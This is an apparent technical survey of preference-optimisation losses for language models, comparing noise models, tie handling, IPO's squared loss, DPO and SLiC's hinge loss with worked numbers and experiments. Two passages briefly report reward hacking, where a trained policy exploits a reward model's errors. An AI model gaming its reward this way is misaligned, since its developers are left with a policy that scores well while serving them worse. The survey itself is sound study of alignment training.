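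Bayesian methods benefit more clearly. They keep a probability distribution over the rewards instead of a single estimate, so a prediction has to average over that uncertainty. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, chose the probit link because this average then has an exact formula. If the distribution over the rewards of items a and b is Gaussian, with means m_a and m_b and covariance matrix C, the predicted probability that a wins is

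Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(1 + C_aa + C_bb − 2C_ab) ).

The 1 is the variance of the annotator's noise, and the other terms are the variance of the estimated reward gap. With an estimated gap of 1 and no uncertainty, the prediction is 84%. If the variance of the estimate is 3, the prediction falls to 69%. A logistic link would require an approximation at this step.

Only prediction is exact. Binary labels make the distribution over rewards non-Gaussian, so Simpson and Gurevych still approximate it during training. Their method beat earlier results on a dataset in which thousands of people judged how convincing arguments were. But it also modelled each person's tastes alongside the consensus, so the improvement is not evidence for Gaussian noise itself.

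### Heavier tails

Even logistic noise may underestimate how often annotators prefer a much worse answer. Under logistic noise, the chance of this falls exponentially as the answer gets worse, but it need not do so in practice, since even a careful annotator can misread a question and choose a terrible answer. Heavy-tailed distributions let the chance fall more slowly.

The Cauchy distribution is the extreme example. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, but the difference between two independent Cauchy errors is again Cauchy, and their scales b₁ and b₂ simply add. The appendix of *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) gives the resulting probability:

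P(y₁ preferred) = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan( (r₁ − r₂)/(b₁ + b₂) ).

The t-distribution has a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, that controls how heavy its tails are. The distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. Ali and Aslam build a comparison model by giving the difference between the two scores a t-distribution. This differs from giving each score an independent t-distributed error, because the difference between two such errors is not generally t-distributed.

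Suppose we rescale these distributions to match the Gaussian at a reward gap of 1, where the better response wins 84% of the time. At a gap of 4, the worse response wins 1.7% of the time under the t-distribution with ν = 2 and 4.3% under the Cauchy, compared with 0.1% under the logistic. A few clearly wrong labels therefore change the fitted rewards less under the heavier-tailed distributions. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* suggests for this reason that Cauchy noise could make learning more robust, but advises that the assumed distribution should match the data.

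Robustness to upsets has a drawback when annotators nearly all agree. The table shows the reward gap each model assigns to a given level of agreement. As before, the gaps are in Gaussian units and the logistic is scaled by 1.7.

| Share preferring the better response | Gaussian | Logistic | t, ν = 2 | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
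| 99% | 2.33 | 2.70 | 5.27 | 17.3 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 4.06 | 16.9 | 173 |

Under Cauchy noise, 99% agreement implies a very large gap, because a moderate gap would produce more disagreement. The best policy's preference for a response grows exponentially with this gap. Suppose the reference policy makes two responses equally likely, with β = 1 in these units. If 99% of annotators prefer the first, the best policy favours it by about 10 to 1 assuming Gaussian noise, 15 to 1 assuming logistic noise and more than 30 million to 1 assuming Cauchy noise.

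The Cauchy loss is also non-convex in the reward gap, unlike the probit and logistic losses. It flattens out when the gap is large and negative, so the training loss may have several local minima even with a linear reward model.

Ali and Aslam tested the t-model on citations among four statistics journals between 1987 and 1989, treating each citation as a vote for the cited journal over the citing one. A goodness-of-fit test favoured ν = 2, 3 and 4, each with a p-value above 0.15, which suggests tails heavier than the Gaussian's. But the data contain only six pairs of journals, and the ranking was the same for every ν. Citing a journal is also not much like judging two answers to the same prompt.

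### A threshold for ties

These continuous distributions never produce ties, but annotators often cannot choose, and some datasets let them record a tie. Rao and Kupper (1967) extended the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to language models in *TODO* (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization).

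Let α > 0 be the threshold. The annotator prefers y₁ if its noisy score exceeds that of y₂ by more than α, prefers y₂ in the reverse case, and otherwise declares a tie. With logistic noise and a reward gap d = r₁ − r₂, the probabilities are

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(d − α), P(y₂ preferred) = σ(−d − α),

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With α = 0.5, two equally good responses each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. At a reward gap of 1, the better one wins 62% of the time, loses 18% and ties 20%. The same construction works with Φ or any other symmetric link.

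For a pair with a clear winner, the loss is −log σ(βρ − α). This is the offset loss of Amini and colleagues with the same offset for every pair, but here the offset represents a range of indifference instead of a known difference in quality. For a tied pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the tie probability, and its slope with respect to the margin z is σ(z + α) − σ(α − z). The slope is zero when z is zero, so a tied pair produces no update if the model already scores the two responses equally. At a margin of 1 with α = 0.5, the slope is 0.44, and gradient descent moves the two rewards closer together.

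DPO has no comparable treatment of ties, so a developer must either discard tied pairs or label them arbitrarily. Guo and colleagues found an example in a widely used version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain almost the same facts and both score 8.5, but the dataset marks one as preferred, and DPO trains on that label as it would on any other.

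They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties (pairs with equal quality scores). They report that TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, both on 1,500 untied pairs from the same source and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. TODO also did better when the training data contained no ties. The tie loss is not used in that setting, so the difference must come from the fixed offset α.

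### Evidence from reward models

An experiment could isolate the effect of noise shape by training the same network on the same labels once each with σ, Φ and a heavy-tailed link, matching the links' scales, and comparing the predicted probabilities on pairs where one response is strongly preferred. Few such tests exist for language models or their reward models, and the closest published experiments also change other things.

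In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a Bradley-Terry reward model with a Gaussian one that learns both a mean and a variance for each response. They built both on Llama 3 models and trained them on datasets with several annotators per pair, using the share of annotators who preferred each response as the label. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on two of their datasets. PPE-P is a second benchmark of preference pairs. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

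| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Gaussian | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Gaussian | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |

Neither model performs consistently better, and Fang and colleagues call them comparable. The two curves are so close that changing the link function alone should make little difference to accuracy. It is more surprising that the learned variances did not help. Fang and colleagues say this is because comparisons cannot determine the scale of the rewards and the noise, and the means and standard deviations in their trained Gaussian models remained strongly correlated.

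Their remedy is to label individual responses as well as pairs. Each response's label records whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that clears the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low threshold only 69% of the time and the high one still 50%, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

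With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer3 rose to between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on whether the labels came from an external reward model or one of two versions of DeepSeek. The improved model therefore had information that the Bradley-Terry model lacked. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning, results deteriorated quickly with both the plain Gaussian model and a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, as the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

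A reward model can also learn the shape of the distribution instead of assuming it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a finite scale of ratings and has the model assign a probability to each rating for each response. The preferred response wins if it draws the higher rating. The distribution can have two peaks, one for readers who admire an answer and one for those who dislike it. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two started from different base models, so how much the flexible distribution contributed is unclear.

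*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) reports tail weights for reward distributions, but these cannot show how heavy the tails of human judgement are. Lochab and Zhang fitted a distribution of plausible rewards around each response and computed its kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a Gaussian. The averages ranged from 2.56 for ordinary chat to 3.90 for difficult chat. These distributions describe the scores of an existing reward model, with Gaussian noise added in training. Lochab and Zhang had also removed the roughly 25% of pairs on which that reward model disagreed with the human label, including any where the human had chosen the worse response and the model had scored it lower.

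## The squared loss of IPO and near-certain preferences

Under every noise model described so far, the fitted reward gap grows without limit as agreement among annotators approaches 100%. Azar and colleagues argue that this makes DPO prone to overfitting, because a large enough gap outweighs any penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their alternative, IPO, bases a response's reward on how often it wins. The reward stays bounded because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, and the resulting method uses a squared loss.

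### A general objective

Azar and colleagues begin with an objective that covers both methods, called Ψ-preference optimization or ΨPO. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, such as an earlier version of the model. For a given prompt, ΨPO looks for the policy that maximises

average of Ψ(p\*(y ≻ y′)) over y from π and y′ from μ, minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y ≻ y′ means that y wins the comparison, Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability p\*, and τ plays the same role as β in RLHF.

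For each response, define g(y) as the average of Ψ(p\*(y ≻ y′)) over y′ from μ. The objective is then the RLHF objective with g as the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to ΨPO with Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. The log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The constant does not affect the optimal policy, so ΨPO, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when β = τ. If the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, ΨPO with log-odds and DPO can have different optima.

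### What happens near certainty

The log-odds are 0 when preferences are evenly split, 2.2 at 90% agreement, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable, since going from 99% to 99.9% affects fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, under the logistic loss, the best possible prediction for a pair is the log-odds of the preference. The log-odds are infinite when the preference is 100%, and the paper's main results assume that every preference lies strictly between 0 and 1.

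An infinite reward gap makes the KL penalty useless. The best policy multiplies the reference odds of y₂ against y₁ by exp(−gap/τ). If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the gap is infinite, so this factor is zero for any finite τ. A developer who sets τ to 1,000 to keep the policy almost unchanged gets the same optimum as one who sets it to 0.001, and neither policy ever produces y₂.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but many look unanimous in a dataset because each pair has few judgements. Suppose that 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and the dataset contains one judgement of the pair. The response chosen in that judgement has an observed win rate of 100%, and there is a 20% chance that it is y₂. With three judgements, the chance that all agree is 52%, and with ten it is 11%. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when each prompt has a single labelled pair,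 as in some public datasets, the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

### From win rates to a squared loss

Azar and colleagues conclude that Ψ should be bounded, and the simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. With this choice, the reward g(y) is the average win rate of y against responses from μ, and the objective is the probability that a response from the policy beats one from μ, minus the KL penalty.

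This bounds how far the policy can move. For any two responses, the solution above gives

log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π\*(y′)/π_ref(y′)] = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so training to the optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). This limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

One could estimate the win rates with a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does. Write u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The optimal policy makes u(y) − u(y′) equal to (g(y) − g(y′))/τ for every pair, so it minimises the average over pairs from μ of

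[u(y) − u(y′) − (g(y) − g(y′))/τ]².

This loss still contains the unknown win rates. The next step replaces their difference with a single label I, which is 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 otherwise:

[u(y) − u(y′) − I/τ]².

The replacement looks wrong at first. For a particular pair, the average of I is p\*(y ≻ y′), which is generally not equal to g(y) − g(y′). But the two losses differ only by a constant once one averages over all pairs. To see why, expand the squares. Both contain the same term in [u(y) − u(y′)]², so only the cross-terms matter. With the label, the average cross-term is

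average of [u(y) − u(y′)] I = average of u(y)g(y) − average of u(y′)(1 − g(y′)) = average of u(y)(2g(y) − 1).

The first equality holds because I equals 1 when y beats y′, which happens at an average rate of g(y) for a given y and 1 − g(y′) for a given y′. With the true win rates, the cross-term is twice the average of u(y)g(y) minus twice the product of the averages of u and g. Two independent draws from μ are equally likely to win, so the average of g is 1/2, and the cross-term again equals the average of u(y)(2g(y) − 1). The argument requires the two responses to be independent draws from the same distribution, and it relies on the log-ratio difference splitting into one term for each response.

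The last step uses each comparison in both orders. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the log-ratio difference is ρ. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the difference is −ρ. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss for a preference pair:

L_IPO = (ρ − 1/(2τ))².

Other works rescale this loss. Tang and colleagues write (βρ − 1)², which is 4τ² times L_IPO when β = 2τ, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) has a version equal to (τρ − 1/2)². All three have the same minimum but different gradients. At τ = 0.1, the gradients of the last version are 100 times smaller than those of L_IPO, so a learning rate that suits one formula may not suit another.

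### A constant target and an average win rate

Every preference pair has the same target, ρ = 1/(2τ), because a single binary label does not indicate how strong the preference is. Preference strength affects the result through conflicting labels. If 80% of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, then 80% of the labels pull the log-ratio difference towards 1/(2τ) and 20% pull it towards −1/(2τ). The squared loss is smallest at the weighted mean of these targets, 0.3/τ.

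For one pair, gradient descent on L_IPO moves the policy in the same direction as DPO, but with a weight of 2(1/(2τ) − ρ), whereas DPO's weight is always positive. The IPO weight is 1/τ at the start of training, falls to zero at the target and becomes negative beyond it, so further training on the pair then pulls the policy back towards the reference.

Suppose that there are two responses, y₁ and y₂, that the reference policy and μ are both uniform, and that a fraction p of annotators prefer y₁. The optimal policy then gives y₁ a probability of σ(log(p/(1 − p))/β) under DPO and σ((p − 0.5)/τ) under IPO. When p = 1, the DPO probability is 1 for every β. The IPO probability is σ(0.5/τ), because y₁ wins three quarters of the time against μ (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and y₂ wins one quarter. That is 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so a larger τ keeps the policy nearer to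 the reference.

Equal values of β and τ can regularise the two policies by different amounts, because DPO's rewards are log-odds and IPO's are win rates. The table therefore sets β to 1 and τ to 0.216, so that the policies agree when 80% of annotators prefer y₁.

| Share preferring y₁ | π(y₁) under DPO | π(y₁) under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.614 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.864 |
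| 99% | 0.990 | 0.906 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The methods behave similarly at ordinary levels of disagreement. They differ when agreement exceeds about 90%, where IPO treats a nearly unanimous preference much like a unanimous one.

With more than two responses, a policy cannot meet the same target for every pair. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. At τ = 1 the target for each pair is 0.5, but gaps of 0.5 from A to B and from B to C add up to 1 from A to C. The least-squares solution is a gap of 1/3 for each neighbouring pair and 2/3 for A and C. These gaps equal the differences between the average win rates, which are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 when μ is uniform. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal probabilities are proportional to e^(5/6), e^(1/2) and e^(1/6), or about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At τ = 0.1 they are about 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001, whereas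 DPO gives A all the probability at any β.

Because the reward is a win rate against μ, the best policy depends on what μ contains. A response can score well because the dataset contains many weak responses that it beats. Halpern and colleagues show that an exact Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by the same average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda score, so it also depends on μ. Given unlimited comparisons, a uniform reference policy and the same μ, IPO and DPO therefore rank responses identically, but they differ in how strongly they favour the top ones.

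### What the squared loss leaves uncontrolled

The IPO loss is quadratic in the policy's logits, and Azar and colleagues prove that its population version has a single minimum if μ covers the same responses as the reference policy, but can have more than one otherwise. Suppose there are three responses and μ samples only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂) but leaves π(y₃) free, so a policy that almost always produces y₃ can also minimise the loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses an example of this kind to show that the KL divergence from the reference can be unbounded at an IPO minimum.

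*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related objection that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not how far each probability drifts from its reference value. Azar and colleagues' claim that IPO "always regularizes" towards the reference therefore holds only for the odds between responses that annotators have compared.

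The constant target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that when the reference policy favours the rejected response by a factor of more than e^(1/(2τ)), a policy with zero IPO loss on that pair still favours it. If the rejected response starts out 100 times as likely and τ is 1, it is still 61 times as likely at zero loss. Correcting the order requires τ below 0.109. IPO is designed to keep the policy close to the reference, so whether this is a fault depends on how good the reference was. But a developer has to choose one τ for all pairs, and a small τ makes the updates large. Hu and colleagues warn that the size of 1/(2τ) and of the reference log-ratios can destabilise gradient descent on the squared loss.

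### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on small bandit problems, in which there is no prompt and the policy chooses one of three actions, which stand in for responses. The policy had one adjustable logit per action. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

In their first test, the dataset had one label for each of three pairs, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged to a policy that always chose the top action, for every τ they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when τ was large, as the calculation above predicts.

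Tang and colleagues repeated this test with other losses. The exponential loss and the Savage loss, which is designed to resist outliers, also tended towards a deterministic policy. The hinge loss and a squared loss cut off at its minimum prevented this, as IPO did. Losses that keep falling as the margin grows therefore share DPO's problem, and a squared loss is one of several ways to avoid it.

Azar and colleagues' second test concerned an action, y_c, that never wins. They report that DPO reduced its probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO the probability depended on τ. They argue that this case is the more common one in practice, because most responses in a large space appear rarely and many will never have won. However, the dataset printed in the paper cannot produce this result. It has one label for y_a over y_b, one for y_b over y_a, and none involving y_c, so neither loss has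 any gradient on the logit of y_c and both have their minimum at the reference policy. Adding one label for y_a over y_c reproduces the reported behaviour. DPO then drives the probability of y_c to zero, while IPO with τ = 1 and a uniform reference leaves it at 23%.

The last test used four actions and preferences that contain a cycle. Each entry below is the probability that the row action beats the column action, and the final column gives the average win rate against a uniform μ.

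| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 |

Preferences among the first three actions form a cycle, while y₄ is preferred to each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that, at τ = 0.1, IPO chose y₄ and DPO chose y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference for y₁ over y₂, which heavily skews the result.

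IPO's choice follows from the table, since its optimal policy with a uniform reference gives y₄ a probability of 78% and y₁ 12%. DPO's reported choice is inconsistent with the table. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that an exact Bradley-Terry fit to evenly spread comparisons ranks options by total win rate, which puts y₄ first. The fit gives y₄ a reward 0.85 higher than y₁'s, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy favours y₄ by nearly 5,000 to 1.

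The explanation about skew applies better to ΨPO with log-odds, which is a different objective here because the preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. But y₄ has a higher average log-odds than y₁ there too, 0.82 against 0.60. If the 99% became 99.9%, y₁ would lead with 1.18, although its average win rate would barely change. Uneven sampling or incomplete training might explain the reported DPO result. For example, if y₂ made up 70% of the sampled actions and the others 10% each, y₁ would win 79% of the time against μ and y₄ only 73%. IPO's optimum would then favour y₁ too, so the experiment is weak evidence that the two losses favour different responses.

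### Replies from practice

Tang and colleagues reply that preferences over real responses are almost never deterministic, and that losses such as DPO's behave reasonably well when preferences are not deterministic. An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this, since DPO's coefficient worked as intended once the data contained disagreement. They kept three actions but drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model in which each action sometimes lost. With a very large coefficient, DPO and IPO both stayed at the reference policy, and with a very small one, both converged to the most popular action.

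This reply is right about the underlying preferences, but training uses the labels, and a pair with only one label cannot show disagreement. The reply therefore depends on the network generalising, so that an annotator's unusual choice on one prompt reduces the model's confidence on similar prompts. A bandit policy with a separate logit for each action cannot generalise in this way.

Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can also limit overfitting. Suppose there are two equally likely responses and one label, and training uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. After 1,000 steps, DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 95% with β = 1 and 68% with β = 10. After 18,000 steps, the probabilities are 99.7% and 74%. Both runs would eventually reach 100%, but β matters a good deal at any realistic stopping point. Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent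 size of the gradients, would reach 100% sooner.

Hu and colleagues accept that such constraints explain why DPO policies still resemble the reference policy in practice. But the final policy then depends on the length of training as well as on β, and the link between DPO and the optimum of the RLHF objective becomes less clear. IPO's optimum stays finite without early stopping, at least for the responses in the dataset.

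Azar and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, leaving that to future work. Their bandit experiments show that the policy minimizing the DPO loss can be independent of the reference policy. But these experiments used a three-logit policy, so they cannot show how close a network with billions of shared parameters comes to that minimum in a typical training run, which is often a single pass through the data.

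## The hinge loss of SLiC

IPO penalises log-ratio differences both above and below its target, whereas a hinge loss penalises only margins that are too small, in proportion to the shortfall. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which made this loss familiar in preference learning, is older than DPO and IPO and was first developed to address a problem in text generation.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, traced the problem to training data that usually contain one target text per input. A model trained on such data learns to give plausible texts a high probability, but does not learn which of two plausible texts is better. One symptom appears in beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable text it has found. A wider search finds more probable texts, but beyond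 a certain width the texts get worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a training stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generated several candidates for each training input, a similarity score ranked them by closeness to the target text, and further training made the model's probabilities follow that ranking. "Calibration" here means that the probabilities put the candidates in the right order, not that they match any observed frequency.

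### The original loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a target with human preference (HF stands for human feedback). Each preference pair contributes

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

The first term is the hinge loss, max(0, δ − g), where g is the gap log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) and δ is the margin that the gap has to reach. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, which requires the preferred response to be at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one. If δ were zero, training on a pair would stop as soon as the two responses were equally probable, and a small later change could reverse their order.

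The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on y_ref, weighted by λ. Here y_ref is a target text for the same prompt, and its subscript does not refer to the reference policy. In SLiC-HF, y_ref is either a human-written summary or the best-ranked of the model's own candidates. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, the second term is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but it doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

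### Which pairs produce a gradient

The table shows the hinge term for three pairs with δ = 1.

| Pair | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | Gap g | Hinge loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misordered | −32 | −30 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Right order, inside the margin | −30 | −30.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Right order, beyond the margin | −28 | −31 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Whenever g is below δ, the gradient is −[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)], which has the same direction as the DPO gradient but a constant weight. The misordered pair therefore gets the same weight as the pair inside the margin, but for more steps. If each response had its own logit and the learning rate were 0.1, each step would widen the gap of either pair by 0.2. The pair inside the margin would reach a gap of 1 after 3 steps, and the misordered pair after 15. The last pair would not move.

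The case for the hinge loss is that a model that returns its most probable candidate needs the candidates in the right order, with a margin to protect that order against small errors. Once a pair is ordered by that margin, further training on it adds nothing and may disturb other pairs. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares SLiC to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a gap as possible. The support vector machine's boundary depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge.

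The results from 2022 support the emphasis on order. After calibration, output quality kept improving as beam search considered more candidates. The calibrated models also hardly needed length normalisation, a common correction for the lower probability of longer texts. Without it, the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the target text, fell by about 5% for the fine-tuned models and about 0.1% for the calibrated ones.

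The hinge loss also requires no assumption about how annotators' errors are distributed. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues argue that converting pairwise judgements into a separate score for each response adds noise that a method based on relative rank avoids. Their ranking model, which reads two summaries together and picks one, matched 73.2% of held-out human choices, compared with 71.3% for a reward model of the same size that scores each summary alone. But the policy still gives each response a single log-probability, so SLiC, like DPO, cannot represent a preference cycle.

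### The later form, with a reference policy

The hinge loss in current training libraries is a different one. Liu and colleagues took DPO's margin and replaced the logistic loss with a hinge, which gives

max(0, 1 − βρ) = β max(0, 1/β − ρ).

They write γ for β here. The required margin is now 1/β, and it applies to the log-ratio difference ρ instead of the gap g. Since ρ equals g minus the same gap under the reference policy, g_ref, the loss is also

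β max(0, 1/β + g_ref − g).

This is the original hinge term multiplied by β, with a required margin that varies from pair to pair. The more the reference policy favours the preferred response, the larger the required margin.

The two forms train on different pairs. Suppose training starts from the reference policy, and the table above describes that policy. The original loss produces no gradient for the third pair. In the later form, ρ starts at zero for all three pairs, so each has a loss of 1 and the same gradient weight, β. With β = 0.5, each pair stops producing a gradient once its gap has grown by 2. The gaps are then 0, 2.4 and 5, so the misordered pair ends with its two responses equally probable. The later form puts that pair in the right order only if β is below 0.5.

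The later form has the advantage of being less sensitive to length. A longer text usually has a lower probability, because each token multiplies the probability by a factor below one. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, the log-probability of a good 60-token answer starts 20 below that of a bad 40-token answer, and the original loss requires training to close that gap and add a margin of δ. In the later form, the difference starts at zero for every pair, whatever the lengths.

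Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for its TRL library, defines the trainer's "hinge" option as the later form, with β as the reciprocal of the margin. PyTorch's torchtune library follows TRL's code and offers the same loss under the name RSOLoss. By default, Twinkle's *DPO Loss* also includes the reference policy and gives the supervised term a weight of zero. Changing both settings brings it close to the original SLiC-HF loss, although Twinkle applies the supervised term to the preferred response. Cerebras also has an option to ignore the reference policy, which it describes as assuming a reference policy that makes all responses equally probable. g_ref is then zero for every pair, and the two hinge terms agree up to the factor β.

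Liu and colleagues compared the two forms by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries and on dialogues with an assistant, with preference pairs collected in three ways for each task. A PaLM 2 model judged the outputs against existing target texts, and the later form had the higher win rate in all six settings, by 1.1 to 7.2 percentage points. On the summaries, the original form did better according to the reward model that had labelled the sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. However, they used a γ of 0.05 for both forms, which gives the original a margin δ of 20. The comparison therefore does not show how the original would have done with the margin of 1 used in SLiC-HF.

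### The same gap for weak and strong majorities

The hinge loss does not estimate how often annotators prefer a response. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer y₁ to y₂, and let g be the gap in favour of y₁, with δ = 1. As long as g is between −1 and 1, the average loss over their labels is

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 − (2p − 1)g.

This is linear in g and decreases as g grows whenever y₁ has a majority. Beyond g = 1, the loss on the majority's labels stays at zero, while the loss on the minority's labels keeps rising. The minimum is therefore at g = 1 for every p strictly between 50% and 100%.

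Under the hinge loss, the best gap is 1 whether 55% or 95% of annotators prefer y₁. The average loss at that gap is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but the trained policy is the same. A logistic fit would give gaps of 0.20 and 2.94. If support for y₁ drops from 55% to 45%, the best gap under the hinge loss jumps from 1 to −1, so a few annotators can reverse the result on a contested pair.

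How much this matters in the later form depends on β. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that makes two responses equally likely, the optimal policy produces the response the majority prefers 99.995% of the time, even if the majority is only 55%. With β = 1, it does so 73% of the time.

These calculations are for an isolated pair. When pairs share responses, the size of the majority can matter again. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, with a 95% majority on each pair, and the dataset covers the three pairs equally. With δ = 1 in the original loss, the best gaps are 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C, so the gap from A to C is 2. If each majority is only 55%, a gap of 2 from A to C adds more loss on that pair than it removes from the other two, because more labels dissent. The best gaps from A to B and from B to C then add up to 1.

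A developer who knows how strong each preference is can vary δ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes δ as either a constant or a difference in score or rank that depends on the prompt. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues tested a margin proportional to the difference in the candidates' similarity to the target text. It raised the average ROUGE score by 3.6% over fine-tuning alone, compared with 4.3% for the constant margin, and they concluded that the order of candidates matters more than the size of the difference. But ROUGE rewards overlap with a single target text, so the result provides little evidence about human preferences of different strengths.

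### The supervised term after the hinge switches off

Once a pair's gap exceeds δ, only the supervised term of the original loss still produces a gradient for that example. This term continues to raise the probability of y_ref, which widens the gap further if y_ref is the preferred response. If y_ref is a different text, the gap may shrink until it falls below δ and the hinge term produces a gradient again.

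A policy might have a separate logit for each of three responses: the preferred one (probability 0.3), the rejected one (0.1) and the target text (0.6). The gap is log 3, or 1.10, so with δ = 1 the hinge gradient is zero. If λ times the learning rate is 0.1, a supervised step raises the target's logit by 0.04 and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.03 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. The gap falls to 1.08. After six supervised steps it is below 1, and the hinge term starts to widen it again. In a language model, whether a supervised step shrinks or widens the gap depends on which of the two responses the target resembles more.

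As with DPO, the probabilities of both responses can fall together. The supervised term counteracts this by keeping probability on at least one acceptable text. Its effect seems to have been small. When Zhao and colleagues removed regularisation in the 2022 experiments, about 85% of the improvement remained. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 500 on Reddit summaries, and the win rate judged by PaLM 2 stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. They dropped the term in their main experiments. The stable win rate is puzzling because at λ = 500 the supervised term should dominate the loss as written and hold the model close to where it started.

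### The SLiC-HF summarisation experiments

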